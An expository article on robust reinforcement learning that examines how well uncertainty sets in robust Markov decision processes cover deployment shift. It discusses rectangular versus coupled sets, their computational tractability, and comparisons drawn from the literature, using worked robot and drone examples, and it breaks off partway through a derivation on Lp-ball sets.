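# How well the uncertainty sets of robust reinforcement learning model deployment shift

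## Robust decision-making and the shifts it is meant to cover

Reinforcement learning trains an agent, such as a robot's controller, by letting it act, scoring the results and adjusting its behaviour towards higher scores. Most of the training takes place in a simulator or on recorded data. The agent then operates in conditions that differ from those in training. Any difference, such as a slicker floor, a weaker motor or a dirty camera lens, is a deployment shift.

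Robust reinforcement learning aims to prepare an agent for shifts before they occur. A designer specifies a set of possible environments, called the uncertainty set, and an algorithm searches for the policy with the best worst-case performance over that set. This worst case is a lower bound on the policy's performance, but the bound may not hold if deployment conditions fall outside the set. If the set includes conditions that never occur, the agent can lose performance by guarding against them.

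### A robot with two routes

The standard model of sequential decision-making is the Markov decision process (MDP). Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, defines an MDP by its states, actions, rewards, starting distribution and transition kernel. The kernel P gives the probability P(s, a, s′) of moving to state s′ after taking action a in state s. The Markov assumption is that earlier history doesn't affect these probabilities once the current state and action are known.

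Take a warehouse robot at a junction, on its way to a charging dock. It can drive up a ramp, which brings it to the dock in one move with probability p and otherwise tips it over and ends the run. Or it can take a corridor, which needs four moves and always works. Reaching the dock earns 100 and nothing else earns anything. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and it may use everything the agent has observed so far. Its discounted return is the expected sum of rewards, with later rewards counting for less:

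R(π, P) = E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … ], with γ between 0 and 1.

With γ = 0.9, the ramp is worth 100p. The corridor pays on the fourth move, so it is worth 0.9³ × 100 = 72.9. Suppose the simulator has p = 0.9. The simulator is the nominal model, the kernel that the designer has estimated or built in. Under this model the ramp is worth 90, which is more than the corridor.

Now suppose the designer does not trust that number and will say only that p lies between 0.7 and 0.95. Those values make up an uncertainty set U of kernels, and the robust objective is

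max over π of ( min over P in U of R(π, P) ).

The ramp's worst return over the set is 70, so the robust policy takes the corridor, whose worst return is 72.9. If the designer narrows the range to 0.8–0.95, the ramp's worst return rises to 80 and the robust policy takes the ramp. An MDP with such a set in place of a single kernel is called a robust MDP.

### The adversary

The inner minimum can be read as a move in a game. *Robust dynamic programming* (Iyengar, 2002) describes a decision maker who picks a policy and an adversary who sees it and picks the kernel in the set that gives it the lowest return. That return is a lower bound on the policy's return under every kernel in the set, whatever process picks the kernel in reality.

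A robust policy's guarantee also depends on the rules that bind the adversary. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Suilen, Badings and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes these rules by whether the adversary's choice at one state restricts its choices at others, and whether its earlier choices bind its later ones. An example from Grand-Clément shows how much the second can matter. An agent keeps returning to a starting state with two actions. One leads to a good state with reward 1 and the other to a bad state with reward 0, and the uncertainty set contains two kernels, which swap the actions' destinations. The best policy that ignores history chooses between the actions with equal probability every time, which guarantees a return of 2.37 at γ = 0.9. A policy that chooses at random once, observes where it ends up, and then always takes the action that leads to the good state guarantees 4.29,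 out of a possible 4.74. It can do this because the adversary must commit to one kernel, which the first move reveals. Robustness in this sense leaves room for learning after deployment, as long as the shift doesn't change over time.

The pessimism of worst-case analysis has two sources, which critics often conflate. *Robust Successor Features* (2026), for example, calls the analysis overly pessimistic because it treats the environment as hostile, and prefers to maximise the average return over the set. Averaging removes the pessimism that comes from taking the minimum, but it also gives up the lower bound on return. The rest of the pessimism comes from kernels that should not have been in the set, which should be fixed by choosing a better set.

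Iyengar reports early figures on how much performance robust policies give up. The test problems were randomly generated stopping problems, in which the decision maker chooses at each step whether to stop or continue, with 100 or 200 states and a horizon of 10 or 20 steps. The uncertainty sets were confidence regions around estimated transition probabilities. At the 95% level, the robust policies did about 15% worse than the ordinary policies on the estimated model, but their worst-case value was more than two and a half times as high. This worst case was taken over the same set that the robust policies were optimised for, so the experiment measures the benefit of robustness when the set is right and does not test whether real shifts fall inside it.

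### From estimation error to deployment

The early literature mostly addressed uncertainty about transition probabilities rather than deployment shift. *Markovian Decision Processes with Uncertain Transition Probabilities* (Satia and Lave, 1973) gave algorithms for the max-min problem in MDPs whose transition probabilities the decision maker does not know for certain. In *Markov Decision Processes with Imprecise Transition Probabilities*, White and Eldeib (1994) described the uncertainty by linear inequalities, which they thought suitable for confidence limits or verbal statements of likelihood. The modern form comes from Iyengar (2005), the journal version of Iyengar's report, and from *Robust Control of Markov Decision Processes with Uncertain Transition Matrices* (Nilim and El Ghaoui, 2005). According to Ou and Bi's (2024) review, *Sequential Decision-Making under Uncertainty*, the two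 arrived at similar formulations independently. Both were concerned with estimation error, because optimal policies can be very sensitive to the transition probabilities, which people estimate from limited data.

Both also wanted sets that a computer could handle, so convenience shaped uncertainty sets from the start. For a general set, even finding the worst-case return of one fixed policy can be NP-hard, as Grand-Clément shows with a reduction from the Hamiltonian cycle problem. Both avoided this difficulty by letting the adversary choose separately for each state and action, an assumption called rectangularity. With this assumption and suitable sets around the estimated probabilities, Nilim and El Ghaoui, in *Robustness in Markov Decision Problems with Uncertain Transition Matrices*, could offer robustness "at practically no extra computing cost". They acknowledged that they derived their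 sets assuming the kernel stays fixed, but solved the game in which it may change at every step, because the fixed-kernel game seemed too hard.

Recent work uses the same methods for a different purpose. *Post-Hoc Robustness for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the uncertainty set for agents that will face perturbations after deployment, and *Improved Sample Complexity of Robust Reinforcement Learning with KL Uncertainty Sets* (2026) gives a set of models close to a simulator as its typical example. The algorithms carry over easily to this purpose, but the guarantee has to be applied with more care.

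### What the guarantee promises

Let P⁰ be the kernel the agent really faces, U a set built from random data, π the robust policy for U and z its worst-case return over U. Grand-Clément sets the basic result as an exercise:

Pr[ R(π, P⁰) ≥ z ] ≥ Pr[ P⁰ is in U ].

The proof takes one line. Whenever P⁰ is in U, the return under P⁰ is one of the returns of which z is the minimum, so it cannot be lower than z. Wiesemann, Kuhn and Rustem (2010), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, follow this recipe: from a history of observations they derive a region that contains the unknown parameters with a probability chosen in advance, and they then look for the policy with the best worst case over it. A 95% region gives a floor that holds with at least 95% confidence. (The floor concerns the expected return. A robot with a floor of 80 can still tip over on any particular run.)

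Covering the true kernel is sufficient for the guarantee but not necessary. Write v for the robust policy's worst-case value at each state. The floor is safe if, at every state, the set contains some next-state distribution whose average v is no higher than the true average. A confidence region ensures this for all policies and value functions at once, even though only one policy will run. Petrik and Russell (2019) argue in *Beyond Confidence Regions* that the resulting sets are needlessly large. In the robot example, if the set is 0.8–0.95 and the ramp really works 97% of the time, the true kernel lies outside the set, but the floor of 80 is still safe.

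The exercise requires the data to come from P⁰ itself. That condition is reasonable for estimation error, but it fails under deployment shift. Suppose the robot practises on a dry floor and succeeds on 90 of 100 attempts. The usual approximate 95% interval for p is 0.84–0.96, and after 10,000 attempts at the same success rate it narrows to 0.894–0.906. Both intervals are valid for the dry floor. If the floor is damp on the day of deployment and p is 0.6, both miss it, and the extra data have only raised the lower end of the interval further above 0.6.

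An uncertainty set meant to cover deployment shift must get its width from knowledge of what can change between training and use. Samples from the simulator help locate the centre of the set, but they don't show how far the real machine may lie from it. Without that information, a 95% confidence level applies only to the estimate made from those samples, not to the deployment.

### Where a shift can enter

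A set of kernels also has a more basic limit, because some shifts do not change the kernel. *RobustRLlib* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a software library and benchmark for robust methods, sorts shifts by where they enter the loop between agent and environment. The six entry points are dynamics, actions, latency, observations, task semantics, and rewards or costs.

Dynamics shifts are the home ground of the robust MDP. The environment responds differently to the same action in the same state because friction, gravity or the robot's own body has changed, or because something pushes it. That is literally a different P, and a set of kernels describes it directly. (Domain randomization, which trains an agent across simulator settings drawn at random, mostly aims at the same kind of shift.)

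Action shifts change the command before it reaches the motors, through a calibration error, say, or a motor that saturates. A kernel can absorb this. If a command a comes out as some other command b with probability A(b | s, a), the agent faces the kernel

P′(s, a, s′) = sum over b of A(b | s, a) × P(s, b, s′).

The formula works as long as the distortion depends only on the current state and command. A loose connector that fails for a minute and then recovers does not meet this requirement, because the distortion also depends on the connector's condition, which is hidden.

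Latency can break the Markov assumption. If commands take effect three steps late, the next state depends on a command that the current state does not record. The designer can restore the assumption by adding the pending commands to the state, which for a robot with four actions multiplies the number of states by 4³ = 64. The result is again an MDP, but its kernel is defined on a larger state space, so no uncertainty set around the original kernel contains it.

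Observation shifts do not change the transition kernel. The floor and the motors behave as the model predicts, but the agent misperceives its state and chooses an action suited to a different one. The probability of each action in a given true state therefore depends on both the sensor error and the policy, but the designer must specify the uncertainty set before the policy exists. The set could still cover this effect if it allowed every action in a state to have the outcome of any other action there. The worst-case movement would then be the same whatever the agent did, so the set would be useless for choosing a route. A model that separates the true state from what the agent observes is a more natural tool.

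Semantic shifts vary the most in which parts of the problem they change. New lighting, a moved camera or distracting objects act mainly through the observations, while a relocated goal or object can change both the dynamics and the reward. If "bring the box" now refers to another box, the physics may be identical and only what counts as success has changed, which no kernel on the original states can represent. Reward and cost shifts also lie outside the kernel. The worst case can be taken over rewards as well, which Grand-Clément regards as a somewhat easier problem than uncertain transitions.

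### Two errors and their consequences

Let D be the set of kernels that deployment can produce. An uncertainty set U can leave out part of D and can include kernels outside D, and many sets do both. The floor may fail if U leaves out part of D. When U contains all of D, the floor holds for every real condition, and any extra kernels can only make it lower than necessary.

Whether either error matters depends on what it does to the policy and to the promise. The robot's ramp gives four cases:

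| What is wrong with the set | Real range of p | Set | Route chosen | Promised floor | Real worst return on that route | Best possible floor |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Leaves out a damp floor | 0.6–0.9 | 0.85–0.95 | ramp | 85 | 60 | 72.9 |
| Leaves out slight wear | 0.8–0.9 | 0.85–0.95 | ramp | 85 | 80 | 80 |
| Includes ice that never forms | 0.8–0.9 | 0.5–0.95 | corridor | 72.9 | 72.9 | 80 |
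| Slightly too wide | 0.8–0.9 | 0.75–0.95 | ramp | 75 | 80 | 80 |

Leaving the damp floor out of the uncertainty set is the serious failure, because it makes both the guarantee false and the route wrong. Leaving out slight wear also makes the guarantee false, but the ramp is still the better route, so a correct set would have led to the same policy. Including ice that never occurs keeps the guarantee true but makes the robot take the long route every day, which loses 17.1 whenever the floor is dry and p is 0.9. If the set is only slightly too wide, the guarantee merely understates how well the robot can perform.

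Judging an uncertainty set therefore means asking whether it contains the real shift, how much it contains that cannot happen, and whether either error changes the policy or its guarantee. The first question is easier to answer from experience than the second. If a robot performs below its guaranteed minimum over many runs, that is good evidence that the set left something out. But a kernel's absence from the logs does not show that it cannot occur. Showing that usually takes a causal argument. For instance, the same wet weather dampens every ramp in a building at once, so a set in which one ramp is soaked and the next is dry contains combinations that never occur in the building.

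## What it means to assume independent errors in each state

Most robust MDPs do not model links between states, such as weather that affects all of a building's ramps. They use rectangular sets, in which anything that can happen at one state can happen together with anything that can happen at another.

### Rectangular sets and the mixing test

Write P(s) for the part of a kernel that belongs to state s, meaning the next-state distributions of all the actions there. An uncertainty set U is s-rectangular if it is a Cartesian product with one component per state:

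U = U(1) × U(2) × … × U(n),

where U(s) is the set of values that P(s) can take. An sa-rectangular set is a product over state-action pairs, so two actions in the same state also vary separately. Every sa-rectangular set is therefore s-rectangular too. The sa-rectangular kind came first, with Satia and Lave in 1973, and Wiesemann, Kuhn and Rustem later gave the s-rectangular kind its name.

Grand-Clément gives an equivalent test. A set is s-rectangular if it contains every kernel that can be built from two of its members by copying, at each state, the entries of one or the other. To be sa-rectangular, it must also contain every kernel built by making that choice separately for each action in each state.

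Suppose a building has 20 ramps and the designer's set contains two kernels, one with all ramps dry and one with all ramps wet. The set is not rectangular, because copying the first ramp from one kernel and the second from the other gives a kernel with both dry and wet ramps, which is not in the set. The rectangular relaxation of the two kernels is the smallest rectangular set that contains them both. To construct it, the designer lists the possible values of P(s) at each state and includes every combination. Here that gives 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 kernels, only two of which are possible.

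An uncertainty set that limits how far each P(s) can be from the nominal model treats errors as independent, because each state has its own limit. A set with a single limit on the total deviation across all states does not. For example, one kernel in the set might deviate by the full limit in the first state only, and another in the second state only. A kernel that takes its first-state transitions from one and its second-state transitions from the other would deviate by twice the limit, so it would be outside the set.

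"Independent" here means that any possible error in one state can occur with any possible error in another, which makes the set of possible errors rectangular. This is a weaker condition than statistical independence. Statistically independent errors satisfy it, but so do strongly correlated errors if every combination has some small probability. The set contains no probabilities, so the adversary can choose a rare combination as freely as a common one.

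The assumption suits estimation error best. If a designer estimates each state's transitions from separate visits to that state, any combination of errors can occur. Even so, if each of 20 errors is equally likely to help or to harm, the chance that all 20 harm is about one in a million.

### How the assumption makes the problem solvable

Policy evaluation means finding the worst return of a fixed policy π, assumed here to be stationary, meaning that it chooses actions based only on the current state. In an s-rectangular set, the adversary chooses a kernel by choosing one element of U(s) at each state, independently of its choices at other states. An agent in an ordinary MDP also chooses one option per state when it picks a policy. The adversary therefore faces an MDP of its own, which Grand-Clément calls the adversarial MDP.

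Its states are the original states, and the adversary's available actions at state s are the elements of U(s). If the adversary chooses P(s), the process moves to s′ with probability

sum over a of π(s, a) × P(s, a, s′),

and the adversary's reward is minus the agent's expected reward for that move. The standard theory of MDPs now applies. For a compact set (one that is closed and bounded), the worst-case value of π at each state is the unique solution of

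v(s) = min over P(s) in U(s) of [ sum over a, s′ of π(s, a) P(s, a, s′) ( r(s, a, s′) + γv(s′) ) ].

We can solve this equation by starting with any guess for v, computing the right-hand side at every state, and repeating with the results as the new guess. Each sweep multiplies the largest error by at most γ, so at γ = 0.9 about 22 sweeps cut it to a tenth.

To find the best policy, let the agent choose its action probabilities at each state before the adversary responds. This gives the robust Bellman equation:

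v(s) = max over π(s) of min over P(s) in U(s) of [ the same sum ].

The warehouse robot's ramp works with a probability between 0.7 and 0.95, and the state after the first corridor move is worth 0.9² × 100 = 81. At the junction, v = max(0.7 × 100, 0.9 × 81) = max(70, 72.9), so the robot takes the corridor, as before. The calculation uses only the values of the next states, however large the rest of the warehouse is.

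If the s-rectangular set is compact and convex, the solution is the best worst-case return over all policies, including those that use history. A single stationary policy attains it from every starting distribution, but that policy may have to randomise. When the transitions of different actions are linked, making one action worse may limit how bad the adversary can make another, and an agent can exploit this by mixing its actions. In an sa-rectangular set, the adversary can make every action as bad as possible without knowing which one the agent will take, so randomising doesn't help. The equation then simplifies to a maximum over actions, with a separate minimum for each action, and the set no longer needs to be convex.

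These convenient assumptions can greatly lower the guaranteed return. In the earlier example of two kernels that swap a good and a bad action, only the starting state is uncertain, so the set is s-rectangular, and a policy that learns from the first move guarantees a return of 4.29. Making the set convex adds a kernel in which both actions lead to either destination with probability one half. The agent can learn nothing from such a kernel, and the guaranteed return falls to 2.37. Making the set sa-rectangular adds a kernel in which both actions lead to the bad state, so the guaranteed return falls to 0. The two real conditions stay the same throughout, so the entire loss comes from the added kernels.

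### Why links between states are hard to handle

Policy evaluation remains NP-hard even for convex uncertainty sets, so an efficient algorithm for it would also solve a large class of problems widely regarded as intractable. The proof, which Grand-Clément adapts from one by Joel Goh and coauthors, uses the standard NP-hard problem of deciding whether a network has a Hamiltonian cycle, a tour that visits every node exactly once and returns to its start.

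The proof turns each of the network's n nodes into a state. The agent has only one action, and it earns 1 whenever it is at the starting node and 0 elsewhere. The uncertainty set contains every kernel that moves only along the network's connections and for which the probabilities of entering each state from all states add up to 1.

The adversary tries to keep the agent away from the starting node for as long as possible. The condition on incoming probabilities limits the average time between visits to n steps. With discounting, the return therefore cannot fall below 1/(1 − γⁿ), which is 2.44 for five nodes and γ = 0.9. It reaches this bound only when every gap is exactly n steps, which requires the network to have a Hamiltonian cycle. This is true even for kernels with fractional probabilities, because they are averages of deterministic kernels that satisfy the same condition on incoming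 probabilities. Computing the worst-case return would therefore show whether such a cycle exists.

The uncertainty set in this proof is convex, and linear constraints describe it completely. The problem is hard because the condition on incoming probabilities links the states. Without that condition, the adversary can choose a connection at each node separately, which is easy to compute. But it may then steer the agent into a loop that never goes back to the start, which gives a return of 1. This result doesn't determine whether the cycle exists.

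The NP-hardness result applies to convex sets as a class, so problems with particular coupled sets can still be easy. But Grand-Clément proves that a compact convex set must be s-rectangular if the robust Bellman equation is to give the right answer for every reward function, starting distribution and discount factor. In this sense, no assumption weaker than s-rectangularity preserves the Bellman equation in general.

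The robust Bellman equation takes a separate minimum at each state, so it gives the same result for a set as for its rectangular relaxation. That result is correct for the original set only if a single kernel in the set attains the minimum at every state. *Dynamic Programming—Compatible Uncertainty Sets in Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, Si and Wang, 2024) calls this the simultaneous solvability property and proves that a compact convex set has it for every objective only if the set is rectangular.

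Grand-Clément's notes also show that, with at least two states and two actions, a compact convex uncertainty set guarantees a policy that is optimal from every starting distribution, for all rewards and discount factors, only if the set is s-rectangular.

Both results depend on the condition "for all rewards". A designer usually has one reward function, and a coupled set may work well with it. Grand-Clément and colleagues also point out that approximations, or algorithms made for a particular kind of set, can solve a robust MDP without dynamic programming.

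### Two routes and one wind

A simple example shows the effect of dropping a link between states. A drone starts on one of two routes with equal probability. A steady wind of unknown direction helps on one route and hinders on the other, so the drone succeeds with probability p on the first route and 1 − p on the second, where p is between 0.2 and 0.8. Success is worth 1.

If both routes share the same p, the expected return is 0.5p + 0.5(1 − p) = 0.5, regardless of the wind. In the rectangular relaxation, the adversary can set p = 0.2 on the first route and p = 0.8 on the second, which would require the wind to blow in opposite directions at the same time. The drone then succeeds with probability 0.2 on either route.

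Now replace the wind with rain, which harms both routes, so that each succeeds with probability p. With a shared p the worst return is 0.2. The relaxation also gives 0.2, because the adversary wants the same value of p on both routes and the link never restrains it. Changing the starting probabilities gives cases in between:

| Success on the two routes | Chance of starting on the first | Worst return, shared p | Worst return, relaxation |
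| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| p and 1 − p (wind) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| p and 1 − p (wind) | 0.9 | 0.26 | 0.2 |
| p and 1 − p (wind) | 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| p and p (rain) | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

The gap can also build up along a single trip. The drone's chance of success is p on the way out and 1 − p on the way back, where p can be as low as 0.2 or as high as 0.8. If both legs share the same p, the worst chance of completing the trip is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16. In the relaxation, p can differ between the legs, so the worst chance falls to 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04.

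Goyal and Grand-Clement (2018), in *Robust Markov Decision Process*, object that rectangular sets do not allow relations between the transition probabilities of different states. A designer indeed cannot impose such a relation, but the set still contains the kernels that obey it, because a coupled set always lies inside its rectangular relaxation. Rectangularity by itself therefore never excludes a correlated shift. But it also includes impossible combinations, which are most harmful when a common cause helps in some states and hurts in others, and the agent is likely to visit both kinds.

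The extra kernels can change the policy as well as the guaranteed return. Suppose the drone can also land at the start of either route for a certain return of 0.4. Under the relaxation, flying guarantees only 0.2, so the drone always lands. With a shared p and an even chance of starting on either route, it should always fly, which guarantees 0.5, or 0.1 more than landing. If the drone is certain to start on the first route, however, sharing p does not raise the guaranteed return from flying, and the drone should land.

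So the best action on the first route depends on how likely the drone was to start there, even though the drone already knows where it is. Grand-Clément uses a similar example to show that a coupled set may have no policy that is optimal for every starting distribution. A Bellman equation can't represent this dependence, because it assigns each state a value regardless of how the agent got there.

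A rectangular set can still leave out real shifts if its range at some state is too narrow, and a designer who finds the results too cautious may be tempted to narrow it. To raise the drone's floor from 0.2 to 0.5 without linking the routes, the designer would have to assume that each route succeeds at least half the time. The floor would then be correct for a drone with an even chance of taking either route. But a drone that always starts on the first route would have the same floor of 0.5, and in the wrong wind it would succeed only 20% of the time.

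### A measured comparison

Goyal and Grand-Clement compared an s-rectangular set with a coupled one on two small problems. The coupled set was a factor set, in which every next-state distribution is a mixture, with fixed weights, of a few distributions that the adversary can alter. In the first problem, an operator decides when to repair a machine that passes through eight stages of wear. Two more states represent a normal and a long repair. In the second, a doctor chooses a low, medium or high drug dose for a patient in one of five health states, and death is the sixth state.

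Both sets allowed each probability to differ from its value in the nominal model by at most τ. Returns are scaled so that the nominal policy, which is the best policy for the nominal model, earns 100 under that model. Goyal and Grand-Clement computed worst cases and also tested each robust policy on 10,000 random kernels whose entries all varied independently by up to τ.

| Problem and τ | Set | Nominal policy, worst case | Robust policy, worst case | Robust policy, nominal model | Robust policy, random kernels (mean) |
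| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Machine, 0.05 | factor | 94.40 | 94.40 | 100.00 | 98.46 |
| Machine, 0.05 | s-rectangular | 91.74 | 91.90 | 99.28 | 97.73 |
| Machine, 0.09 | factor | 90.04 | 90.04 | 100.00 | 97.55 |
| Machine, 0.09 | s-rectangular | 85.46 | 86.62 | 97.81 | 95.79 |
| Patient, 0.05 | factor | 50.26 | 50.26 | 100.00 | 82.08 |
| Patient, 0.05 | s-rectangular | 45.75 | 52.09 | 91.48 | 74.52 |
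| Patient, 0.09 | factor | 35.63 | 36.56 | 92.92 | 73.77 |
| Patient, 0.09 | s-rectangular | 31.51 | 38.69 | 89.56 | 64.94 |

The policies from the s-rectangular set did worse under the nominal model and on the random kernels in every case. The loss was small in the machine problem and up to about nine points in the patient problem. In the machine problem, the factor set's robust policy was the same as the nominal policy, so guarding against that set did not reduce performance. Goyal and Grand-Clement conclude that the factor set is the less conservative model.

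These differences can't come from ignoring links between states. In both problems the reward depends on the current state and action, not on the next state. For such rewards, Grand-Clément and colleagues prove that a factor set gives every stationary policy the same worst case as the set's own rectangular relaxation. If Goyal and Grand-Clement had dropped all the links in their factor set and changed nothing else, the factor rows of the table would have been the same.

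The sets differed in size and shape. Each set also limited total deviation, the sum of the absolute changes in the probabilities. In the factor set, the limit for any one action was √S × τ, where S is the number of states. In the s-rectangular set, all A actions in a state shared a limit of √(S × A) × τ, and the adversary could use all of it on one action. Against a policy that always takes the same action in a given state, the s-rectangular adversary could therefore use up to 41% more deviation in the machine problem and 73% more in the patient problem. The machine results fit this explanation. At τ = 0.09, the nominal policy lost 14.54 points in the s-rectangular worst case, 46% more than the 9.96 points it lost in the factor worst case.

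The shared limit has the opposite effect in the patient problem, where the best worst-case return was higher for the s-rectangular set (38.69) than for the factor set (36.56). The factor set therefore cannot lie inside the s-rectangular one, as Goyal and Grand-Clement also note, because adding kernels to a set can never raise its worst case. A policy that mixes three doses forces the s-rectangular adversary to divide its allowance among them, whereas in the factor set each dose has its own limit.

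The experiment is good evidence that one ordinary way of building an s-rectangular set produces cautious policies. It doesn't isolate how much of that caution comes from rectangularity, and random kernels around a nominal model poorly represent the shifts in a real clinic or factory.

### What a relaxation is good for

A designer who believes that states share a common cause may still have good reason to compute with a rectangular set. For any policy and any uncertainty set, Grand-Clément and colleagues show that

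worst return over the sa-rectangular relaxation ≤ worst return over the s-rectangular relaxation ≤ return under every kernel in the set.

The floor from a relaxation is therefore valid for the coupled set inside it. The drone's floor of 0.2 still holds when only the wind varies, but it is lower than it needs to be. Computing the exact floor for a coupled set may be intractable. The relaxation's floor can be computed by sweeping repeatedly through the states, as long as the minimum at each state is easy to find. Efficient methods for finding that minimum exist for many common set shapes, including intervals and several kinds of distance ball. The resulting policy is also simple to deploy, since it needs no memory and doesn't depend on where the agent starts.

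The designer can also check how far the relaxation might underestimate a policy's worst-case return. The policy's return under any realistic kernel is an upper bound on its worst return over the coupled set. If the drone always flies, trying p = 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 gives 0.5 each time, so its true worst case lies between 0.2 and 0.5. A narrow gap between the bounds would mean that modelling the link could improve the estimate for that policy only slightly.

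The designer can also learn from the kernel the adversary chooses. In the rain, the worst kernel has p = 0.2 on both routes, which can really happen, so the floor is exact. In the wind, the worst kernel needs two opposite winds at once. This doesn't prove that the floor is too low, because a realistic kernel might give the same return, but the designer can see which link between states to try adding first.

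## Sets that link errors across states

If the worst kernel in a rectangular set combines errors that cannot occur together, the designer can exclude that combination by linking errors across states. The designer can cap the number of states that deviate from the nominal model, limit the total distance from that model, build all transitions from a few shared factors, or derive the transition probabilities from shared parameters. Linking errors can raise the worst-case return over the set, and this higher bound is safe as long as deployment cannot produce the excluded kernels.

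### A cap on the number of deviating states

Suppose a task takes ten steps, each in a different state, and the agent completes it only if every step succeeds. Each step succeeds with probability 0.99 normally and 0.90 when degraded. With no degraded steps, the agent completes the task with probability 0.99¹⁰, or about 0.90. An adversary that may degrade every step can lower this to 0.90¹⁰, or about 0.35. If the adversary may degrade at most two steps, the lowest probability is 0.90² × 0.99⁸, or about 0.75.

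The case for such a cap is that independent faults seldom coincide. Kumar, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Dual Formulation for Non-Rectangular Lp Robust Markov Decision Processes*, argue that large errors in all states at once are very unlikely, and cite an earlier paper on coupled sets, *Lightning Does Not Strike Twice*. If each of the ten steps degrades independently in 5% of runs, more than two degrade in only about 1.2% of runs.

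Now suppose that a low battery degrades all ten steps together in 5% of runs. Each step still degrades 5% of the time, so the fault counts for each step look the same as before. But in those runs the chance of completing the task is 0.35, not the guaranteed 0.75. The cap makes the set less conservative by ruling out faults that affect every step at once, which also rules out common-cause faults like this one.

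The capped set is easy to solve. What the adversary can still do depends on the past only through the number of degradations it has left, so dynamic programming works again once the state includes a counter. Let V(i, b) be the worst chance of completing the task from step i when the adversary can still degrade b steps. Then

V(i, b) = min( 0.99 × V(i + 1, b), 0.90 × V(i + 1, b − 1) ),

with the second option available only if b is at least 1. The counter has three possible values, so ten states become 30.

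Mannor, Mebel and Xu generalised this idea in 2016 with k-rectangular sets. In such a set, once the transitions at any group of states are known, at most k cases remain for the other states. The ten-step set has k = 3, because the other steps may contain up to two, up to one or no further degradations. Grand-Clément and colleagues explain that the best policy may depend on history, but can be computed efficiently if the state is enlarged to track past transitions. The method needs a finite horizon, and the decision maker must observe the transition probabilities that actually applied. A robot normally sees only whether a step succeeded, and one success is weak evidence of whether its probability was 0.99 or 0.90.

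The counter also changes what the agent should do after a fault. Suppose four steps remain, completing the task is worth 1, and the agent may stop now for a certain 0.85. If no steps have degraded yet, the worst-case chance of completing the task is 0.90² × 0.99², about 0.79, so the agent should stop. If two steps have already degraded, the set allows no more faults, so the chance is 0.99⁴, about 0.96, and the agent should continue. But if a low battery degraded those two steps, it will degrade the remaining four too. The chance is then 0.90⁴, about 0.66, and the policy continues when it should stop.

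### Shared factors

The factor set from the machine and patient comparison has the form

P(s, a, s′) = sum over i of uᵢ(s, a) × wᵢ(s′).

Here the wᵢ, called factors, are the distributions that the adversary can alter, and the uᵢ(s, a) are fixed weights. The set is r-rectangular if the adversary chooses each of the r factors separately from its own set Wᵢ. This condition alone makes the problem solvable. Goyal and Grand-Clement show that without it, any uncertainty set can be written as a factor set, with one factor for each state-action pair.

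Their algorithm alternates between factors and states. Given the current values v, it first finds the lowest average value that each factor can produce:

βᵢ = min over wᵢ in Wᵢ of [ sum over s′ of wᵢ(s′) v(s′) ].

It then updates each state:

v(s) = max over a of [ r(s, a) + γ × sum over i of uᵢ(s, a) βᵢ ].

Each sweep needs r minimisations, whereas an sa-rectangular set needs one for every state-action pair. With S states, A actions and a target error of ε, the running time grows as r × S³ × log²(1/ε) + S × A × log(1/ε). An optimal policy can be deterministic.

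The algorithm also shows why dropping these links leaves the worst case unchanged when rewards don't depend on the next state. All states share the same v, so the wᵢ that is worst for one state is worst for every state that uses that factor, and the adversary never has to trade one state off against another. A factor set can represent rain that harms both of the drone's routes. It can't represent the wind, which improves one route whenever it worsens the other, because the factors vary independently.

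Grand-Clément and colleagues construct wider families of sets, in which the weights also vary, or in which some states share factors and others vary freely. When rewards don't depend on the next state, each of these sets has the same worst case as its s-rectangular relaxation. They conclude that researchers looking for less conservative sets should turn to ones that need methods other than dynamic programming.

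Goyal and Grand-Clement obtained their factors by factorising the nominal kernel numerically, which took 12 factors for the 20 state-action pairs in the machine problem. This method groups transitions that are similar under the nominal model, but their errors may not be linked. For example, two machines with identical nominal wear rates may be in different factories, where their actual wear rates could change independently.

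### One limit on total distance

A global Lp ball contains every kernel whose total distance from the nominal kernel N is at most β:

( sum over s, a, s′ of |P(s, a, s′) − N(s, a, s′)|ᵖ )^(1/p) ≤ β.

With p = 2 this is the ordinary notion of distance, and the ball is a sphere with its interior.

Kumar and colleagues give a geometric argument for these sets. A ball's rectangular relaxation resembles a cube, and most of a high-dimensional cube lies near its corners, outside the ball. In ten dimensions, the ball fills only 0.25% of the cube. But volume does not reflect how often each kernel occurs. A low battery, for example, moves all ten steps in the same direction, and so towards a corner.

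In the ten-step task, suppose that only the probabilities of success and failure at each step can change. Degrading one step changes both probabilities by 0.09. A kernel with two degraded steps is then at an L2 distance of 0.18 from the nominal kernel, and one with all ten degraded is at about 0.402. A ball of radius 0.18 therefore excludes the low battery, but it includes a milder fault that lowers the success probability of every step to 0.95, which gives a completion chance of about 0.60.

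| Set for the ten steps | Worst chance of completing | Includes all ten steps at 0.90? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| At most two degraded steps | 0.75 | no |
| L2 ball, radius 0.18 | 0.60 | no |
| L2 ball, radius 0.403 | 0.35 | yes |
| Each step separately between 0.90 and 0.99 | 0.35 | yes |
| All steps share one value between 0.90 and 0.99 | 0.35 | yes |

Once a set includes the common-cause fault, its floor cannot be above 0.35, and the plain rectangular set already reaches that figure.

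To evaluate a policy over an Lp ball, Kumar and colleagues treat the ball as a union of infinitely many sa-rectangular balls. The adversary first divides its allowance among the state-action pairs, giving each a radius b(s, a), and then picks the worst kernel within those radii. That kernel always has the form

P(s, a, s′) = N(s, a, s′) − b(s, a) × k(s′).

The adversary thus moves probability between next states in the same direction k everywhere, and only the amount differs. With this form, the worst-case return of a policy becomes

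J − γ × max over b and k of [ ⟨k, v⟩ ⟨d, b⟩ / (1 + γ⟨k, v_b⟩) ],

where ⟨x, y⟩ is the sum of the products of matching entries. J is the policy's return under the nominal kernel, v its values there, d its discounted number of visits to each state-action pair, and v_b the values it would have if b were the reward. The loss is large when k takes probability from valuable states and the policy often visits the places where b is large.

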